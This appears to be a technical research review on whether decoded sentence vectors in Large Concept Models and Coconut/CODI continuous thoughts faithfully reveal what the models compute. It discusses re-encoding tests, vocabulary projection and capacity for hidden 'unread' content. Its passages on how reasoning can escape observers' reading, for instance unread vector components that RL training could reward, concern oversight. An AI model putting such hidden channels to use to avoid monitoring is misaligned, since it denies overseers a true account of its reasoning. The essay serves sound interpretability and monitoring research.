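Ordinary sentences are very redundant. If the vector leaves it unclear whether Dr. Ur "cautioned" or "warned", the rest of the sentence rules out most other verbs, and either word will do. But "There are 36 rolls" and "There are 38 rolls" are equally good English, so the decoder has only the vector to choose between them.

There is some evidence that SONAR places sentences close together when they are nearly identical in wording but differ in meaning. In the search test by Duquenne and colleagues, the nearest English sentence was wrong 15.2% of the time when the candidates included altered copies, but only 1.4% of the time when they didn't. The alterations changed a number, a name or a causal relation, and the published average does not separate them. The test also compares sentences across languages, which adds errors, but most of SONAR's mistakes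 came from confusing a sentence with an altered copy.

Small decoding errors accumulate over the steps of an arithmetic solution. If a decoder reports the number in each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it will report a five-step solution entirely correctly only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). An observer who sees 3 × 12 = 38 can't tell whether the model miscalculated or the decoder misreported a correct 36.

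Code has the same problem with symbols. A program that says "less than" where the original said "less than or equal to" may still run, but it will give different results at the boundary. Another short forum study, *Investigating internal representations of correctness*, trained simple classifiers on SONAR vectors to find out what the vectors record about correctness. The classifiers judged whether code was valid with 96% accuracy and whether text was grammatical with 93%. For arithmetic they reached 76%, and only on addition. So the vectors contain good evidence that a line is well-formed code, but this is much easier to store than which variable the line uses.

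Barrault and colleagues suggest that fragility scores could help filter difficult samples out of an LCM's training data. They also trained an LCM with less weight on fragile sentences. This slightly raised how often its predicted vectors singled out the true next sentence, from 75.4% to 76.5% on web text and from 78.8% to 80.7% on Wikipedia, though the team kept equal weights for its later models. But filtering would make the average readout look better partly because the model had less practice with numbers and identifiers, which an observer often needs to check.

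### Checking a decoded sentence by encoding it again

An observer of a running model doesn't have the original sentence to compare with the decoder's output, but can check that output by encoding it again. If a vector *x* decodes to a sentence that encodes to *x*′, the distance ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ should be small when the decoding is correct. A large distance suggests that the sentence does not match the vector.

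Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf developed this idea for SONAR in *Forewarned Is Forearmed*, presented at the LREC conference in May 2026. They found that certain coordinates of the vector are sensitive to disturbance and can indicate decoding errors. Their detector, which they describe as accurate, relies on the consistency between successive rounds of encoding and decoding. They also explored changing the sensitive coordinates to correct the errors.

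Re-encoding the decoded sentence and measuring its distance from the original vector is probably the most practical safeguard for reading SONAR vectors, since it needs only the encoder and decoder. It is likely to miss errors that barely change the vector. If "36 rolls" and "38 rolls" have almost the same vector, misreading one as the other will produce almost no distance. Large errors, such as a vector that decodes to an unrelated sentence, should be much easier to catch. The sensitive coordinates might help if some of them respond strongly to a changed digit, but a detector would have to be tested on such pairs before anyone relied on it for arithmetic.

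### Truer or only more fluent?

SONAR's decoder is itself a language model. It generates text one token at a time, and at each step it draws on the vector and on what it has learned about likely text. Duquenne and colleagues warn that the decoder's own language modelling may restore information that the vector does not contain. An idealised decoder would weigh the two sources by Bayes' rule:

P(sentence | vector) ∝ P(vector | sentence) · P(sentence)

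Imagine a model that has made a mistake, so that its vector represents "A dozen eggs is 13 eggs". Suppose the vector favours 13 over 12 by 20 to 1, while ordinary text favours 12 over 13 by 100 to 1. The decoder should then prefer 12 by 5 to 1. It will print a true statement about eggs and a false one about the vector, and the observer will miss the mistake they were looking for. (The odds are invented, but any decoder with a strong sense of likely text will behave like this when the vector's evidence is weak.)

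The vector-editing tests in *Investigating representations in the embedding* show something similar on a small scale. In one test, the vector for a sequence containing "cat" was added to a sentence's vector, and the vector for the same sequence with "dog" was subtracted. This turned every "dog" in the sentence into "cat". A more careful choice of sequences changed only the "dog" in the fourth position. These edits worked because the result was still a plausible sentence. But an attempt to replace the verb in "dog a bit dog b" with "apple" gave "dog a likes dog b", although "likes" was in neither the sentence nor the edit. The post concludes that the decoder tends to produce valid text even from a corrupted vector, though the meaning may change.

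As the post describes it, the edit in that example subtracted "apple" from "bit", which is the wrong way round for inserting "apple", so the failure may be partly a mistake in the experiment or in the write-up. The author also asks readers to treat the conclusions with caution. But the general conclusion that fluent output is weak evidence of a vector being in good condition fits how the decoder works.

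The post also describes a part of the vector that the decoder ignores. The vectors for English and Spanish versions of the same sentence differed by a small, nearly constant vector. Adding this difference to an English sentence's vector moved it almost exactly to the Spanish one's position without changing the decoded text. The vector therefore contains information about the source language that the decoded text omits. This omission is harmless, but it shows that a good reconstruction does not guarantee a complete reading.

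Higher reconstruction scores are evidence of a more accurate readout on average, because BLEU compares the output with the original sentence and does not reward smoother prose alone. On web text, the noise-trained decoder scored 87.5, up from 75.7, which means it reproduced many more of the original words from the same vectors. However, some of those words may have been ones that a better language model could guess, and BLEU does not distinguish guessed words from words recovered from the vector.

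Noise training teaches the decoder to give the same sentence for a whole region of nearby vectors. This helps when a small displacement is noise, but it could also teach the decoder to ignore a displacement that reflects a difference in meaning, such as 36 versus 38. The slower decline in the fragility study does not distinguish between these cases, since it shows only that the output stays closer to the original text when the vector moves.

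*Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, OmniSONAR, that addresses part of the problem in the vectors themselves. Its encoder still produces 1,024 numbers, but training pushes each sentence's vector away from those of subtly altered copies. In the search test with altered sentences, the finished system matched 6.1% of sentences wrongly across 201 language varieties, against 15.3% for SONAR. The altered copies used in training account for only a small part of that gain. In shorter trial runs, replacing SONAR's squared-error objective with one that pushes different sentences apart lowered the error rate from 12.5% to about 9%, and adding the altered copies lowered it to 7%. Vectors that are further apart should help any decoder distinguish similar sentences. Training also included code and mathematical expressions, and errors in matching equivalent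 pieces of code across programming languages fell from 26.9% to 16.6%.

Decoded text also improved, with a neural network's quality score for translation into English on Flores rising from 0.817 for SONAR to 0.878 for OmniSONAR. Janeiro and colleagues changed both the encoder and the decoder, and they note that the quality of decoded text depends on the decoder's training and capacity as well as on the vectors. The score therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better vectors. An observer also can't use the new decoder directly on an existing LCM, because OmniSONAR's vectors form a different space.

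Janeiro and colleagues trained a much larger decoder, built around Llama 3.2 3B, to reconstruct whole documents from their sequences of OmniSONAR vectors. On 100 documents averaging 6,725 characters, it reached a BLEU score of 99.71. Its score for single words was 99.9, or roughly one wrong word per document. No language model could guess a thousand words of unfamiliar text this precisely, so nearly all the wording must be present in the vectors.

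The large decoder uses all of a document's vectors at once, so if a name is unclear in one sentence, it can take the name from another. This makes the document more accurate as a whole, but the decoder could also attribute a detail to one vector when only its neighbour contains it. That is a limitation for an observer trying to find the step at which a model went wrong, because they need to know what each vector holds separately.

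Li tested a model trained to continue a text from its ReconSpan vectors instead of reconstructing it. Its continuations were about as predictable to an independent language model as human ones, a common measure of fluency, but it supplied the exact last word of a passage only 10.0% of the time. Li also encoded each short stretch of the passage on its own, decoded the vectors back into text with ReconSpan's decoder, and gave the text to an ordinary Llama model, which got the last word right 72.5% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the first model received different vectors, each computed from all the text up to that point, but it does suggest that vectors of this kind can hold exact wording that a large, fluent model fails to extract.

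A more direct test would encode pairs of sentences that differ in a single digit, name or operator, add a little noise to the vectors, and count how often each decoder returned the right sentence. In some pairs, the original would be the less likely sentence. A decoder that did better on the likely sentences and worse on the unlikely ones would have become more fluent but less accurate, even if its average BLEU score had gone up.

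## Does the decoded sentence report what the model is using?

The vectors an LCM predicts, unlike those in the reconstruction tests, can land anywhere in SONAR's space. Barrault and colleagues describe the vectors of real sentences as a cloud of separate points, and acknowledge that a small modelling error can put a prediction where there is no valid sentence. SONAR's decoder still produces text from such a vector. An observer needs to know how closely the text matches the vector, and whether the LCM uses the text or the vector for its next step.

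### Two distances

Barrault and colleagues suspected that the decoder might shift an unusual vector to the nearest plausible sentence, and they used a pair of distances to detect this. If *x̂* is the predicted vector and *x* is the vector of the true next sentence, the distances are

ℓ₂ = ‖*x̂* − *x*‖

ℓ₂-r = ‖encode(decode(*x̂*)) − *x*‖

The second is the round-trip distance, which measures how far the decoded sentence is from the true one after SONAR re-encodes it. The table gives the results for C4, a collection of web text.

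| Model | ℓ₂ | ℓ₂-r | Change | Contrastive accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 0.204 | 0.261 | +0.057 | 69.1% | −0.105 |
| Two-Tower, default schedule | 0.265 | 0.261 | −0.004 | 75.4% | 1.134 |
| Two-Tower, wide sigmoid schedule | 0.307 | 0.265 | −0.042 | 80.3% | 1.154 |

A noise schedule determines how much training happens at each noise level, and the wide sigmoid schedule spreads training across a broad range of levels. Contrastive accuracy is the share of other sentences that are further from the prediction than the true next sentence is. Mutual information measures how much better a small language model can predict the decoded sentence when given the ten sentences before it.

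Base-LCM's predictions are the closest to the true vectors, which is what it is trained for. But decoding and re-encoding them adds 0.057 to the distance, so the decoded sentence's vector must be at least 0.057 away from the predicted vector on average, since a smaller shift could not add that much. Barrault and colleagues treat a large difference between the distances before and after this step as a sign that the predictions are unlike real sentence vectors.

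Two-Tower's change of −0.004 means that its vectors and decoded sentences are, on average, about equally far from the true sentences. They could still be far from each other, so the change doesn't show that the decoded sentences match the vectors. If the two errors were at right angles, the vector and the decoded sentence would be √(0.265² + 0.261²) ≈ 0.37 apart, farther than either is from the true sentence. The averages are compatible with any separation from 0.004 to 0.526. The re-encoding check would measure that separation directly, but Barrault and colleagues did not report it.

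With the wide sigmoid schedule, the round trip brings the prediction closer to the true sentence. This could happen if each predicted vector had an extra component of length 0.155, at right angles to the differences between sentences, which the decoder ignored. Removing it would reduce the distance from 0.307 to 0.265. Such a component would also explain why this model is the best of the three at singling out the true sentence even though its predictions are the furthest from it, because it would increase the distance to every candidate by a similar amount. The component might be leftover noise or it might contain information about the text, and we can't tell which from the distances.

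The round-trip distance is also a weak indicator of whether the decoded text makes sense. It is nearly the same for all three models, yet Base-LCM's mutual information is slightly negative, which means the preceding text made its sentences a little less predictable. After fine-tuning on stories, Base-LCM scored 0.482 and Two-Tower scored 0.938 on an automatic coherence measure that runs from 0 to 1.

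All of these distances come from predictions made from the true earlier sentences, so the model's own errors never entered its context. In a free run, where the model continues from its own output, those errors do enter the context and can grow. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the error of a vector predicted from the true history from the error of a free run, and examines when a small error of the first kind fails to control the second or the predicted tokens. The C4 figures therefore probably make the vectors an observer would find midway through a long generated text look better than they are.

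### Averages that decode to sentences

Base-LCM's C4 distances are about what one would expect if it predicts the average of several plausible continuations. If ten continuations are equally likely and each is at distance 1 from the others, their average is about 0.67 from each. A model that picks one at random is right one time in ten and at distance 1 otherwise, so its expected distance is 0.9. The averaging model scores better, with about 0.75 times the expected distance, although its vector matches none of the ten.

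If the decoder turns the average into one particular sentence, that advantage should disappear. Base-LCM's distance is 0.204 before decoding and 0.261 afterwards, a ratio of 0.78. Two-Tower, which does pick a continuation, has the same round-trip distance. Real continuations are not equally far apart, so the match is only rough. Barrault and colleagues point out that the low contrastive accuracy and mutual information also support the averaging explanation.

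Suppose the baker's story could continue with "The baker sold 20 rolls" or "The baker burned 20 rolls", and Base-LCM predicts a vector halfway between. The decoder might print either sentence. It might also print "The baker lost 20 rolls", which is fluent and was not one of the likely continuations. (The example is invented.)

Decoded text is sometimes bad enough that an observer can tell something went wrong. *SONAR-LLM* trained several kinds of model on simple children's stories and had GPT-4o grade the continuations. For grammar, a squared-error LCM scored 2.1, a diffusion LCM 3.9 and an ordinary language model 9.1. These models had up to 900 million parameters, fewer than Meta's. When a vector happens to decode to a good sentence, the observer gets no such warning.

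### What the next step receives

If the LCM continues from the decoded sentence, the compromise between "sold" and "burned" would be lost before the next step. If it continues from the predicted vector, the compromise would remain. Then, if a later sentence mentioned smoke in the kitchen, an observer who had read "The baker sold 20 rolls" would not know where the smoke came from.

The LCM almost certainly continues from the vector it predicted. Barrault and colleagues define each prediction as conditioned on the preceding sentence vectors, and they describe no step that re-encodes the decoded sentence. They explain that SentenceVAE has to re-encode because its input and output vectors belong to different spaces, whereas an LCM uses SONAR's space for both. One of their stopping rules compares each new vector with the previous one and ends the text if they are too similar. The instructions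 for Meta's released code, reproduced in Gitpedia's *Large concept model*, list settings for the number of denoising steps and the amount of noise but don't mention re-encoding.

Anything the decoder drops is still available to the next step, including the extra component that the wide sigmoid schedule may produce. Two vectors that decode to the same sentence can therefore lead to different continuations.

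This doesn't mean that the LCM has learned to pass information to itself in the unread part of its vectors. During training, the earlier sentences in its context are always real ones encoded by SONAR, so the loss doesn't reward passing such information from one sentence to the next, just as it doesn't reward passing it between denoising steps. Unread content is more likely to arise by accident, as with an average, and the model may not use it well because it never saw such vectors as input in training. This argument would no longer hold if someone trained an LCM by letting it run freely and rewarding it for correct final answers, because training would then reward useful content in the unread part of a vector like any other useful content.

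### How much room is there for unread content?

A SONAR vector has 16,384 bits, roughly 60 to 73 times as many as a 15-token sentence needs. That length is the middle of the range that Barrault and colleagues assume. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, put the information in a token at 15 to 18 bits, based on the size of current vocabularies, so 15 tokens need 225 to 270 bits. The true ratio may be higher, since most tokens are partly predictable from those before them and carry fewer bits than this maximum.

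But this is only an upper bound on the hidden content, and a very loose one. The last few digits of each number are of no use to the model if small errors swamp them. Information theory gives a standard estimate of the effect. If the useful signal in a number has *S* times the variance of the noise, and both follow a normal distribution, the number can carry at most

½ · log₂(1 + *S*) bits

With *S* = 4 this is 1.16 bits per number, or about 1,190 bits for all 1,024 numbers. The vector then has room for four or five sentences instead of sixty. The value 4 is arbitrary, since nobody has measured how much noise an LCM tolerates in its input, but any realistic value gives a total far below 16,384 bits.

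Shao and colleagues ran into the same gap between storage and usable capacity when they built CALM, a model that predicts one vector for every four tokens. A vector of 10 numbers was enough to reconstruct four tokens with over 99.9% accuracy, but they found it practically impossible to train a language model on such vectors, because a tiny prediction error could turn the text into something unrelated. Their final version uses 128 numbers for four tokens and stays accurate under substantial noise. At that rate, 15 tokens would take 480 numbers, a little under half of a SONAR vector.

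SONAR also seems to use much of its precision to encode the sentence itself. Quant-LCM's 832-bit approximation has about three times the bits a 15-token sentence needs, yet the decoder recovered the wording much less well from it than from the full vector. Many of the bits that look spare in the first calculation are therefore needed for ordinary wording.

Finally, the estimates show that a sentence vector is large enough to hold more than its sentence, but not whether the model uses that capacity. A bit can influence the answer only if one step puts it in the vector and a later step responds to it, and an experiment is needed to test whether both happen.

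### SONAR-LLM and the text bottleneck

SONAR-LLM is trained through the frozen decoder, so its predictions should decode well. GPT-4o's ratings support this, with the largest SONAR-LLM model scoring 7.1 for grammar and 6.0 for coherence, compared with 3.9 and 2.9 for the diffusion LCM.

Base-LCM's squared-error loss penalises a mistake in any of the vector's 1,024 numbers, while SONAR-LLM's loss penalises only mistakes that change the decoder's output. SONAR-LLM can therefore put anything in directions the decoder ignores, and a predicted vector could decode perfectly but still be far from the vector of any real sentence. If the model then used that vector as its next input, its training would offer less protection than Base-LCM's against content that the decoded sentence doesn't show.

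The released code, which is on Hugging Face, avoids this. At each step it decodes the predicted vector into text, encodes that text with SONAR, and adds the new vector to the history in place of the predicted one. It also generates several candidates at each step. By default, it makes four noisy versions of the model's last hidden state, decodes a sentence from each, and ranks the sentences by decoder probability. It keeps up to four partial texts and returns the best one at the end.

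In this program, the text is a bottleneck between sentences. The history consists entirely of vectors made from text, so anyone with the text and SONAR's encoder can reconstruct exactly what the model will receive next. The one exception is an optional setting to discourage repetition, off by default, which keeps a record of recent noise directions outside the text. The paper does not describe the re-encoding of text into vectors during generation. It does describe training, where the model receives the vector of the true previous sentence. Re-encoding keeps the model's inputs at generation time similar to those it received in training.

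CALM has the same kind of bottleneck, but for performance. Shao and colleagues first tried feeding each predicted vector straight back into the model, but this made the model noticeably worse, apparently because it had trouble unpacking such a compact input. They now decode the vector into four tokens and feed those in instead.

The bottleneck prevents content from passing from one sentence to the next without appearing in the text. But the computation inside the layers that choose the next sentence is as hidden as in any transformer. The observer may also overestimate how much information the model has, because encoding loses details too. If the text says "36 rolls" but SONAR encodes "36 rolls" and "38 rolls" as almost the same vector, the model may be unable to distinguish the two numbers in the next step.

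In one of the paper's experiments, a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to retrieve exact numbers from long texts got 21.6% right with the frozen decoder and 41% when the decoder was trained as well. Part of the problem was therefore in turning vectors into text, not in the encoder's handling of the long text. For ordinary summaries, training the decoder made no significant difference. An observer who wants accurate numbers may do better with a decoder trained alongside the model, but that decoder is no longer an independent check on what the vectors mean.

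### The re-encoding test

An experimenter can test whether an LCM uses unread content by removing it. The experimenter lets the LCM continue a text from its predicted vector *x̂*, then replaces *x̂* with encode(decode(*x̂*)), lets the LCM continue again from the same point, and compares the two continuations. A diffusion LCM should start from the same random noise both times, because different noise would also change the continuation.

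If the continuations agree across many texts, the decoded sentences contain everything in the vectors that affected the continuations. If they disagree, content could have been lost, or the LCM could be sensitive to any change of that size. A useful control would be to move *x̂* by the same distance in random directions and measure how often the continuation changes. The experimenter should also check whether re-encoding makes the answers better or worse, because the text can change when re-encoding removes either useful information or an error.

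Agreement does not prove that the model uses the sentence, however. It may be ignoring that position altogether. In the baker's problem, an LCM could compute the final answer from the question and pay no attention to the vector that decodes to "There are 36 rolls on the three trays." To test for this, the experimenter edits one fact. SONAR encodes the decoded sentence and a copy with 36 changed to 38, and the experimenter adds the difference between these two vectors to *x̂*:

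*x̂* + encode("… 38 rolls …") − encode("… 36 rolls …")

This changes the number but keeps the unread part of *x̂*, which replacing the whole vector would also replace. The experimenter should also decode the edited vector to check that it now gives 38. If the model's answer changes to 18 rolls left after the baker sells 20, the answer depends on the number the observer read. If the answer is still 16, the model took the number from somewhere else.

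Hwang and colleagues published the closest comparison. Their GPT-2 sentence models either decode each predicted vector into a sentence and encode it again before continuing, or pass the vector on directly. One variant encodes each sentence on its own, as SONAR does, while another uses vectors trained to predict the next step from everything before it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for these two variants.

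| Task | Separate sentences, re-encoded | Separate sentences, vector passed on | Predictive vectors, re-encoded | Predictive vectors, passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (logic) | 83.6 | 86.0 | 91.4 | 92.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 28.5 | 27.5 | 35.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8k (mathematics) | 38.9 | 29.6 | 39.0 | 37.4 |
| Blocksworld (planning) | 32.9 | 30.8 | 70.0 | 70.5 |

The largest difference is in mathematics, where re-encoding raised the score by 9.3 points with separately encoded sentences. The outcome therefore changed on at least 9.3% of the problems. This means the model's answers depended on something in the vectors that the decoded sentences leave out, and its effect was mostly harmful. Hwang and colleagues think that decoding filters out small numerical errors before they accumulate. They tested this by adding random noise, which did more damage when the model passed its vectors straight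 on than when it re-encoded them, and more damage in mathematics than in common-sense questions.

ProsQA is the only task where all four variants that Hwang and colleagues tested did better without re-encoding, by 1.2 to 2.4 points. They believe it helps on this puzzle to track several possibilities at once, which a single sentence could not express. The differences are small and all four variants answered the same questions, so I would not put much weight on them. But they are in the direction we would expect if the vectors held some useful content that the sentences left out.

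Similar scores with and without re-encoding are also weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem. On Blocksworld, the predictive vectors gave 70.0% with re-encoding and 70.5% without, but the model may have solved partly different problems in each mode. A proper test would compare the answers problem by problem, but Hwang and colleagues report only totals. Their models also differ from an LCM in encoder, training and size.

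One re-encoding test has been run on an actual LCM, but only on its input. In the video experiment by Qiu and colleagues, the LCM wrote better summaries from the clips' original vectors than from vectors of their decoded captions. The original vectors came from a video encoder, so the result may not apply to vectors that the LCM predicts. No published study appears to have run the re-encoding test on an LCM's own predictions or edited a single fact in one of them. Meta has released the training code for Base-LCM and Two-Tower, along with SONAR's encoder and decoder, so most of the work would be training a model to test.

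## What can be read from a continuous thought?

Coconut has no counterpart to SONAR's decoder, so an observer can either project its continuous thoughts onto the vocabulary or make the model continue in text. Both methods produce readable output on some problems, partly because of how Coconut is trained.

### How thoughts take the place of written steps

A marker token directly after the question switches a Coconut model into latent mode, in which it produces continuous thoughts, and another marker returns it to ordinary text. If the first marker is at position *i*, the inputs up to a later position *t* in latent mode are

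*e*(*x*₁), …, *e*(*x*ᵢ), *h*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₊₁, …, *h*ₜ₋₁

where *e*(*x*) is the embedding of token *x* and *h* is the last hidden state at a position. The first continuous thought is therefore the hidden state at the marker itself, and each further pass through the layers produces one more. Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier that decides when to stop, and also a fixed number of thoughts. The two worked about equally well, so they chose the fixed number. On GSM8k the model gets six thoughts, whether the problem takes two steps or five.

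Training starts from written reasoning and removes it in stages. The GSM8k training data gives each step as a bare equation, so the baker's problem would go through these stages:

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| Initial | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 20 = 16; answer 16 |
| First | Two thoughts; 36 − 20 = 16; answer 16 |
| Second | Four thoughts; answer 16 |
| Final | Six thoughts; answer 16 |

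When Hao and colleagues skipped the training stages and trained a model on questions, thoughts and answers from the start, it solved 14.4% of the GSM8k problems, compared with 34.1% when trained in stages. This was slightly worse than a model with no reasoning steps.

At every stage the loss covers only the text after the thoughts:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | question, thoughts, earlier written tokens)

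In the first stage, this rewards the model for predicting "36 − 20 = 16" and the answer. It never compares the two thoughts with "3 × 12 = 36", the step they replaced. Hao and colleagues stress that the objective trains the thoughts to help predict later reasoning, not to compress the missing words. A thought that contained 36 would help, because the next equation begins with 36, but training would equally reward any other vector from which the later layers could produce the same equation.

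### An output layer with no target

Training a decoder like SONAR's requires pairs of vectors and texts. Coconut's training includes no text that a particular thought should represent, so these pairs don't exist. Hao and colleagues therefore leave the next-token probabilities undefined in latent mode.

It would be too strong to call the thoughts undecodable, though, because vocabulary projection works on any last hidden state. There is particular reason to expect sensible results in GPT-2, where the output layer's table of weights, *W*, is also the table of input embeddings. The score of a token *v* is then

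*e*(*v*) · *h*

which is large when the thought points in roughly the same direction as the embedding of *v*. If a thought lies close to the embedding of "36", the model's next pass receives nearly the same input as if the model had written "36". Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, justify vocabulary projection for Coconut on these grounds.

Reading thoughts through the output layer scores single tokens, so it can't list a number or name made up of several. It also misses any content in directions that match no token. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), which compares models read this way with one that has its own decoder, describes the result as "only fragments".

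### Intermediate numbers in the token lists

Hao and colleagues published one projected thought from a word problem. The answer was 3 × 3 × 60 = 540, and the first step could be either 3 × 3 = 9 or 3 × 60 = 180. The likeliest tokens for the first thought included "180", "180" with a leading space, and "9", so both possible first results appeared. They interpreted this as a distribution over two ways of solving the problem.

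*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives a longer example. Carmen needs 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and the problem is to find how long she takes to solve 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. A Coconut model based on GPT-2 correctly answered 70. The table shows some of the model's three most likely tokens at each position. The "answer marker" is a symbol that comes before the answer in the training data.

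| Position | Tokens near the top of the list | What they could mean |
|---|---|---|
| First thought | Answer marker, 3, 10 | The numbers in 10 × 3 |
| Second thought | 30, 20 | The result of 10 × 3 |
| Third thought | End-of-text marker, "whereas" | Nothing obvious |
| Fourth thought | Answer marker, 5, 8 | The numbers in 5 × 8 |
| Fifth thought | 40, 44 | The result of 5 × 8 |
| Sixth thought | Answer marker, 30 | The earlier result, ready for the sum |
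| Hidden state after the sixth | 70, 74 | The result of 30 + 40 |

This is about as legible as continuous thoughts get. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the models they studied rarely encode operators in a form that projection can show, so even here the reader has to infer the third column. Someone who had not seen the question could probably guess that 3 and 10 are multiplied to give 30, but would find "44", "20" and "whereas" harder to interpret.

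### Making the model continue in words

For the logic puzzles in ProsQA, Hao and colleagues used a different readout. They inserted the end marker early, after *k* thoughts, so that the model had to write out the remaining steps. A ProsQA question lists made-up facts such as "Every shumpus is a rempus" and asks which of two categories a person belongs to. The written steps have a fixed form, so the name after the word "Every" shows which category the model is going to use next. A made-up name takes several tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs:

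*P*(name) = *P*(first token) × *P*(second token | first token) × …

In the published example, the correct answer is that Alex is a bompus. The facts place Alex directly in four categories. After one thought, the model gave "lempus" a probability of 0.33, "grimpus" 0.32, "zhorpus" 0.16 and "sterpus" 0.01. No fact leads from sterpus to anything else. After two thoughts, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", a category two steps from Alex. The model's written continuation ended in an irrelevant category after one thought, but solved the puzzle after two.

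Hao and colleagues interpret this as a search tree in which the first thought keeps several branches open, the second concentrates on one, and the probabilities estimate how promising each branch is. They found a similar trend across the test set, where the second and third candidates had a noticeable share of the probability after one thought and a smaller share after two. The model was also better at telling right categories from wrong ones when a category was close to a dead end, as one would expect if it had fewer paths left to consider.

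But these probabilities describe only what the model would write next, which is narrower than the content of the thought. An ordinary language model also spreads probability over several names before writing its next step, and that alone doesn't show that it is exploring all of them. The model's output also depends on the whole question and every earlier hidden state, so some or all of the 0.33 for "lempus" could come from the facts about Alex in the question rather than from the thought.

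The readout can also miss information. A thought might already contain "bompus", the final answer, but a model that has to complete "Every …" with the next step would not be expected to write it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that the favoured candidate in the first thought is usually the model's final answer, and that the model settles early instead of exploring. This is hard to reconcile with the ranking by Hao and colleagues, which after one thought includes only the categories directly attached to the person, whereas the answer is on average almost four steps away. Both may be right about what they measured, since the same thought could lead to "lempus" when the model has to write a step and to "bompus" when it has to answer.

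### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested vocabulary projection on more than a thousand problems. Besides Coconut, they studied CODI, a 2025 method that trains one model to solve problems both in writing and with continuous thoughts, and aligns the hidden states of the two versions at one key token. CODI also passes each hidden state through a small network before feeding it back, so a projection of the hidden state isn't quite a projection of the model's next input. They trained both methods on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, using six continuous thoughts. They limited the readout study to arithmetic because the models almost never needed their continuous thoughts for the logic puzzles.

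Their first method looks for a solution the experimenter already has. It takes the ten most likely tokens at each position and works backwards from the answer. For Carmen's problem, it starts at 70 and looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, then for 10 and 3 before the 30, and 5 and 8 before the 40. If it finds all the numbers in a possible order, the trace counts as found.

On problems that Coconut with GPT-2 answered correctly, this search found the reference solution 54% of the time. Adding other valid solutions to the list raised the figure to 65%, and letting the search take numbers from the question, without finding them in a thought, raised it to 93%. For the other three models, this last change made a much larger difference, raising the figure from 8–17% to 65–71%. Their thoughts mostly contain the results of calculations, without the numbers used to calculate them.

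The higher figures come from an easier test than "a complete trace" suggests. In the baker's problem, 3, 12 and 20 are all in the question, and a model that answers correctly has already given the 16. Only 36 is left to find, and it counts if it appears anywhere among the ten tokens at any of several positions.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked for chance matches by searching for solutions borrowed from other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five borrowed solutions was found only 2% to 8% of the time, so chance explains little of the result. These figures may somewhat understate the role of chance. If a borrowed solution also had to end in a number near the top of the list at the answer position, as the search procedure implies, most would fail there, whereas the real solution passes whenever the model is right. A stricter control would keep the correct answer and change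 only the intermediate numbers.

The search also found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. In one of these, Bailey has $100 after receiving an allowance of $5 a week for 8 weeks, and the question is how much money Bailey had at first. The right solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. The model answered 140, which was also at the top of the list at one of the later thoughts, so it had apparently added the 40 instead of subtracting it. But the search reported the correct solution as present, because 40 appeared in an early thought and 60 was sixth in the list at the answer position. Someone who looks for a known solution can therefore find it in the thoughts even when the model did something else.

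Success also fell as solutions got longer, from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones for Coconut with GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% for CODI with GPT-2. Only a small part of Coconut's decline comes from longer solutions having more numbers to find. A five-step solution has four intermediate results, compared with one in a two-step solution. If the search found each of the four independently 99% of the time, it would still find all four 96% of the time (0.99⁴). Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect that the models have trouble maintaining long solutions in their thoughts.

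They also examined correctly answered problems where the search failed, and they regard their figures as a lower bound. In one case, the reference solution adds up three people's crabs in two steps, but the model seems to have added all three at once. In another, the thought contained 30 where the reference had 30/100. In a third, the intermediate result 21 was missing, but the lists included "210" and "2100", which may have been the model's version of 21. More flexible matching would recover such cases, but it would also produce more accidental matches.

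### Reading without the answer key

The second method by Dilgren and Wiegreffe does not need a reference solution. It assumes that the most likely whole number at each thought is the result of a step, and tries every way of computing it from the question's numbers, earlier results and numbers at a preceding position. To choose between these candidates, it changes a number in the question and checks whether the number in the thought changes as predicted.

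One example uses a CODI model based on Llama and a word problem in which Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, so the total is 390. The top-ranked number at the third thought is 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10.

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Top number at the third thought |
|---|---|---|---|
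| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The subtraction is clearly the better explanation. In this way the method pieces together 22 − 5 = 17 at the third thought, 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth, and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer. *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, December 2025) reports the same positions in a similar CODI model, with the two intermediate results of three-step problems found in the third and fifth of six thoughts.

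In the medals example, the top number at the second thought is already the total, 39, before 17 has appeared anywhere. The method skips it because it can't build 39 from the numbers available at that point. But when the question gave Ali 23 medals, the second thought's top number changed to 41, which is 23 + 18, so the early 39 was probably not a coincidence. The model may have calculated the total directly, for example as 22 + 22 − 5. If so, the step-by-step order in the assembled trace comes partly from the search rules, which only accept a result once the numbers it is built from have appeared.

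Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the method to 460 test problems in which every number was distinct and fitted into one token. For Coconut with GPT-2, they found a trace for 93% of the correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The strictest figure deserves the most weight, because the loosest rule would also have accepted the wrong explanation of Ali's 17, since both explanations give 18 when 22 becomes 23.

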